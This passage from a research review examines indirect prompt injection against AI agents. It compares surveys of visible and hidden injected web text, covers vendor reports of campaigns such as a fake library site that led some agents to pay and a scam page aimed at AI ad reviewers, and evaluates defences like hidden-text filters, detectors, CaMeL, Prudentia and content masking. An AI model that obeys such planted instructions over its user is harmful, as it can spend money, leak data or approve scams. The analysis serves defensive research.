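A subtler attacker might write a review that asks for something close to what the user wants, the approach that worked best in tests by Gong and colleagues. Such a review doesn't need the usual phrases and may not look odd enough to need hiding, so the survey would probably miss it. The visible share of all injected text could be higher than the survey's figure, but nobody knows by how much.

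Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases and removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners. Of the 123 candidates left, 116 were false alarms, such as ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo then switched to searching for hidden text, which doesn't depend on set phrases but excludes all visible text.

The web survey also covers only public pages, so it leaves out email and most content behind a login. It can miss text in other languages, encoded text and text in images, and it would miss a site that shows an injection only to particular AI agents. An attacker targeting one company's assistant would be more likely to send an email than to publish a web page, so the survey may provide little evidence about the attacks that matter most to that company.

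### Reports from Google and security companies

In April 2026, Google described its own search of Common Crawl. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, guidance on how to summarize a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. It also found some attempts at theft or destruction, mostly by individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

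The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. It also doesn't break them down by delivery method.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, does give one, and it looks very different from the survey's. Visible plain text was the most common delivery method in the team's monitoring data:

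| Delivery method | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Visible plain text | 37.8 |
| Text inside HTML attributes | 19.8 |
| Styling that stops the browser from displaying the text | 16.9 |
| Text or containers shrunk to nothing | 6.5 |
| Text in the background colour | 4.9 |
| Text positioned off screen | 3.5 |
| Other | 10.6 |

(The team's chart gives 18.6% for HTML attributes, but the shares add up to 100% only with the 19.8% in its text.)

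Text hidden by styling adds up to 31.8% of Unit 42's cases. Among cases where the text is either visible or hidden by styling, 54% are visible in Unit 42's data, compared with 8% in the survey.

Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Both visible examples in the report are in page footers, which the survey's browser test may have counted as hidden. The two samples also seem to contain different kinds of injection. 14.2% of the injections in Unit 42's sample aim to destroy data, while only about 1% of the survey's injections contain system or database commands.

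Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases it counted or how it selected them, so its 37.8% could come from a small or unusual sample. The survey's figure deserves more weight, but the disagreement between the two is another reason to doubt that the survey's figure is precise.

Most of the individual cases in these reports are hidden. Unit 42 describes 12, two of which are visible. Sewani describes ten in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for Forcepoint, and the only visible one is a command to delete files. Sewani suggests that whoever wrote it either didn't care whether people saw it or assumed that few would read that part of the page. These examples are weak evidence of what share of injected text is hidden, because the companies may have picked the most striking ones.

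The clearest case of hiding text from human readers is a scam page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page used a fake discount and invented comments to advertise military glasses. Its code contained 24 injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. The scam depended on shoppers trusting the page, so the instructions had to be hidden from them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed AI ad reviewer.

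Some authors have no reason to hide text meant for AI agents. Unit 42's report opens with a visible request that agents not follow the commands it discusses. Its readers are mostly interested in security and are unlikely to mind.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, both of which hid their instructions. In one, a fake documentation site for a programming library presented a $3 payment as a routine step to get a licence key. The site put its instructions for agents in structured data and off-screen text, but it also showed payment options to human developers.

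Zscaler gave an agent access to a simulated payment tool with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. Zscaler didn't test a version of the site without the hidden text, so it is unclear whether those four would have paid after reading only the visible text.

The other campaign impersonated a cryptocurrency service and used hidden text to present the fake site as the official one. No model accepted the fake when the real site was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other sources alongside it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake. Here too, the visible page was designed to mislead, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden text.

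### Do people notice visible injections and remove them?

No published study seems to measure how often moderators, site owners or email recipients notice a visible injection, or how quickly they remove it. This is a serious gap, because most of the case for hiding text depends on these figures. Competitions don't fill it. In the arena run by Dziemian and colleagues, for example, the concealment test examined the agent's reply and not the planted text.

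The closest evidence comes from *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), in which 39 people did online tasks, such as filling in forms, on altered copies of real websites. In one task, each participant saw a pop-up privacy policy with malicious commands in its fine print. The text was readable, but 38 of the 39 accepted the policy. About 90% accepted it and then entered sensitive information that the task didn't require.

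The same policies worked on six AI agents 18% to 74% of the time, though for agents, success meant carrying out the planted command. People were therefore not an obvious safeguard. If readers in general are this inattentive, visible injections may last nearly as long as hidden ones, and hiding them would make little difference.

But privacy policies are an extreme case, because people are used to accepting them without reading them. A sentence that gives orders to an AI would probably stand out more in a three-line review. The participants were also using invented personal details and had no responsibility for the site. A moderator who reads posts all day, or an employee trained to spot suspicious emails, might do much better.

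People may also notice something odd without recognizing it as an attack. *SusBench* (2025) added manipulative design features, such as unwanted offers, to shopping and other websites and interviewed the participants afterward. Only four (13.8%) suspected that the researchers had planted these features. Others thought companies were using them to sell things or collect customer data. A reader might similarly mistake a strange sentence in a product description for clumsy marketing and ignore it, although the features in this study were not prompt injections.

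About a third of the injections that the web survey found in page elements were gone by January 2026, three months after the crawl. The researchers' explanations include expired listings and changed forms, so it is unclear whether anyone had noticed the injections.

Khodayari and colleagues also looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This shows that many injections last a long time, but not how many disappear quickly. If someone posted a visible injection in June 2025 and a moderator deleted it the next day, the October crawl would not have found it. A better test would start with newly posted injections, record whether each is visible or hidden, and track how long it stays up.

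### An example with invented numbers

Removal could make hiding valuable even if models treat hidden and visible text exactly alike. Suppose that attackers post 1,000 visible instructions and 1,000 hidden ones on a forum. Moderators delete 80% of the visible ones and 20% of the hidden ones before an agent loads the page. The agent follows 5% of the instructions it receives, whichever kind they are. All of these figures are invented:

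| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still there when an agent loads the page | 200 | 800 |
| Followed by the agent (5%) | 10 | 40 |

If a benchmark placed each instruction directly in a tool output, hidden and visible instructions would both have a 5% success rate. Its designers might conclude that hiding makes no difference, even though it would make the attack four times as effective on the forum.

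Hiding the instructions would lose its advantage if the agent's software dropped three quarters of the surviving hidden ones, because the model would then receive 200 hidden and 200 visible instructions. If the attacker owned the site, nobody would delete the instructions, so all 2,000 would survive. The agent would then follow 50 of each kind, as long as its software kept the hidden text. The only benefit of hiding the text would be that the page looks normal to visitors.

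## What do the results imply for defences that remove hidden text?

Removing hidden text is a worthwhile defence, especially for documents such as CVs, but it does nothing against the readable instructions that the main benchmarks tested. Detectors that classify text by its wording catch many blunt instructions but few subtle ones. Limiting what outside content can make an agent do gives the strongest protection. This works equally well for hidden and visible text, but the agent completes fewer tasks, costs more to run or asks its user for approval more often.

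### Comparing the file with the page

A filter for hidden text compares what a person sees with what the model would receive, then flags or removes text that only the model would receive. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does this for PDFs and web pages. The tool first searches each block of text for wording similar to any of ten phrases typical of injections. When it finds a match, it renders that part of the page as an image and runs text recognition on it. If the suspicious words are missing from the recognised text, the tool reports them as hidden.

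The comparison doesn't depend on how someone hid the text. Murray made 26 test files using nine hiding methods, and the tool found the instruction in every one. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents he collected, mostly CVs and scientific preprints. But he found many of these documents by searching the web for phrases similar to those on the tool's list, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that the tool would find hidden instructions worded differently.

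To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. The organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

A low false alarm rate is essential because hidden instructions are rare. If one document in 1,000 contained them, a reviewer would see about one false alarm for each real case at Murray's rate. The best detector that Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested wrongly flagged 4% of harmless PDFs, which would mean about 40 false alarms for each real case. Their test was harder, though, because many of the harmless files were near copies of the injected ones.

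These tools also need little computing power. Murray's took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, which is fast enough for a recruiter's inbox but slow for an agent that opens dozens of pages. Deleting comments that a site never displays is much faster, and it stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay of GitHub injections.

Hidden instructions to an AI also have few innocent uses, so removing them seldom harms the user. Exceptions include messages from GitHub projects to their own agents. One preprint in Murray's collection contained an instruction for AI reviewers to include a certain phrase, so that the authors could tell if a reviewer had used AI. Other hidden text, such as image descriptions for blind visitors, is often useful, so a filter that strips everything invisible would do more damage than one that also checks the wording.

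A filter that removed all hidden text would remove about 88% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in their survey of the web.

### What a perfect filter would miss

Murray's collection also included six documents with visible instructions, and the tool flagged none of them. It ignores visible instructions by design, because otherwise it would flag any article about prompt injection, including Murray's own paper, which prints several injections as examples.

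But AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP mostly test visible instructions, so a perfect filter for hidden text would hardly change their results. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, it would have stopped at most about a tenth of the successful attacks.

Attackers who can no longer hide their text may write it visibly instead. A filter for hidden text then helps only to the extent that people notice the visible text and remove it. In the earlier invented forum example, forcing the attacker to use visible text would prevent three quarters of the successes, but it would prevent none if moderators never removed anything.

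### Detectors that judge the wording

A detector that reads the text itself can, in principle, catch visible injections too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested 12 such detectors for web agents, half of which examine text and half images. The table shows how often at least one of the text detectors flagged a planted passage:

| Where the text came from | Explicit instruction? | Passages | Detected (%) |
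|---|---|---|---|
| Added page elements | Yes | 62 | 100.0 |
| Other web page text | Yes | 114 | 98.3 |
| Emails and messages | Yes | 31 | 71.0 |
| WASP posts and issues | Yes | 84 | 60.7 |
| Image captions | Yes | 94 | 40.4 |
| Pop-ups | Yes | 216 | 1.4 |
| Image captions | No | 204 | 8.3 |
| Added page elements | No | 186 | 0.0 |

The detectors caught 17 of the 390 passages without an explicit instruction (4%). They caught 48% of the passages with one, or 74% excluding pop-ups. Liu and colleagues attribute the low rate on pop-ups to other text that obscures the instruction. The image detectors did much better on pop-ups, flagging 85% of the screenshots that contained them, probably because a pop-up visibly changes the page.

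The researchers also rewrote the WASP passages to keep the attacker's aim but remove the explicit instructions. The best text detector, which uses GPT-4o to judge the text, caught 36% of the rewritten passages, compared with 70% of the originals. In the main results, the same detector caught 61% of the originals, so its verdicts may vary between runs. The researchers didn't test whether the rewritten passages still worked on an agent. Subtler wording may also be less effective, which would make the drop in detection less serious.

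The combined text detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issues. Pages contain an average of 6.7 of these, so if the errors are independent, an agent that stopped at every alarm would abandon about 15.5% of harmless pages. *WebSentinel* (2026) tries to locate the injection within the page by picking out suspicious segments and then having a language model judge each one.

Classifiers made for chatbots also transfer poorly to agents. On tasks that *INFUSE* chose because attacks often succeeded there, two of these classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Repeatedly reminding the agent to obey only the user's request reduced it to 14.3%. The defences didn't all run on the same tasks, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The attacks were static, so an attacker who adapted to the reminders might do better.

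### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

Other defences are designed on the assumption that some injections will get past any detector. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, splits the work between two models. One receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program for the task. The other reads emails and documents but has no tools, so an injection that misleads it can't directly trigger an action. According to the technology site TechSpot, the software that runs the program tracks which data came from untrusted sources, and can block a sensitive step or ask the user to confirm it.

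If a user asks for a summary of today's email, the program contains no step that sends anything, and an instruction in one of the messages can't add one. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after more than two years in which he saw very little progress.

*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of the 629 attacks succeeded. But the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. A rival's test may understate CaMeL's performance, which depends heavily on the set-up. CaMeL writes its program before it receives any tool output, so it needs the output's format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out the format, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add it to get reasonable results. Kolluri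 and colleagues cite a smaller loss in task completion, of up to 30%, for defences of this general kind.

CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer, because it normally looks at the screen before choosing each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes a single plan in advance, with branches for everything it might encounter. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Planted content can't add steps to such a plan, but it may still influence which branch the agent takes.

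*INFUSE* found no clear benefit from a CaMeL-style check on agents that work through a command line. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time with the check and 46.5% without it, which is within the margin of error. The check used CaMeL's principle but did not rebuild the whole system, and the paper limits its conclusion to that version. A command line may also be an especially hard case, since a single tool can do almost anything and it is hard to tell from the user's request which commands to allow.

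### Prudentia: fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Untrusted tool outputs go into sealed variables, which the agent can pass to other tools without seeing their contents. If the agent opens one, any later action with real consequences generally needs the user's approval. The agent can take these rules into account when planning and avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

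The agent can also ask the user to vouch for content before opening it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval. FIDES, an earlier system of the same type, completed 50.1%, and an agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 37. Prudentia's overall completion rate was slightly lower (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

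These runs contained no attacks. Kolluri and colleagues argue that no attack could succeed, but their argument assumes that the labels are correct and that users reject harmful actions. Users may not do so if approval requests are frequent, because people get used to approving them without reading. Reducing the number of requests may therefore improve security as well as convenience.

On WASP, no attack succeeded and Prudentia never needed approval, while the ordinary agent averaged between one and four approvals per task. But WASP is an easy case for this design because its tasks don't require reading what other people wrote.

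### Untrusted-content masking: hiding the text from the agent

Nikolić and colleagues apply a similar idea to web pages. Their software replaces reviews, comments and other outside content with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs information from the replaced content, it asks a separate model. That model can reply only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so its reply can't contain an instruction.

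None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded with masking, compared with 17% against the undefended agent and 8% with a warning in the prompt. In 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, agents with masking did as well as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, four of the 41 types of task needed free text, such as a contributor's name, and the agent could complete these only if the user approved the text first.

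The separate model can still give a wrong answer of the right type, which might lead the agent to act on the wrong project. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. When the researchers labelled one untrusted element as trusted, attacks succeeded 6% of the time. A language model that labelled elements from the page's structure missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

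### Combining the two approaches

Masking leaves the site operator's own text in place, on the assumption that the operator is honest. But in the web survey, site operators placed most of the injections and usually hid them. A filter for hidden text would remove many injections that masking leaves in place, though it would miss the visible comments that masking blocks.

The filter also helps when the harm is in the model's answer. A model that scores CVs may have no dangerous tools to restrict and may return only a number, but white text on a white page could still raise that number. Comparing the text in the file with the text visible on the page addresses this problem directly. If an applicant writes the instruction in black instead, the recruiter has a chance to see it.

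Approvals give developers another reason to deal with hidden text, because a user who vouches for an email may see only the formatted version while the model also receives the hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues warn that approval screens need careful design so that attackers can't manipulate what people see. Developers could strip hidden text before asking for approval or show the user exactly what the model will receive.

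For an agent that can send email or spend money, limits on its actions should come first, because there is strong evidence that readable instructions can work. These limits will often need to be combined with other defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the defences it reviewed can't support tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. In those tasks, a model or a person has to judge the content. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that limits are still valuable there, because they can replace a page of raw text with a narrow question that is easier to answer correctly.
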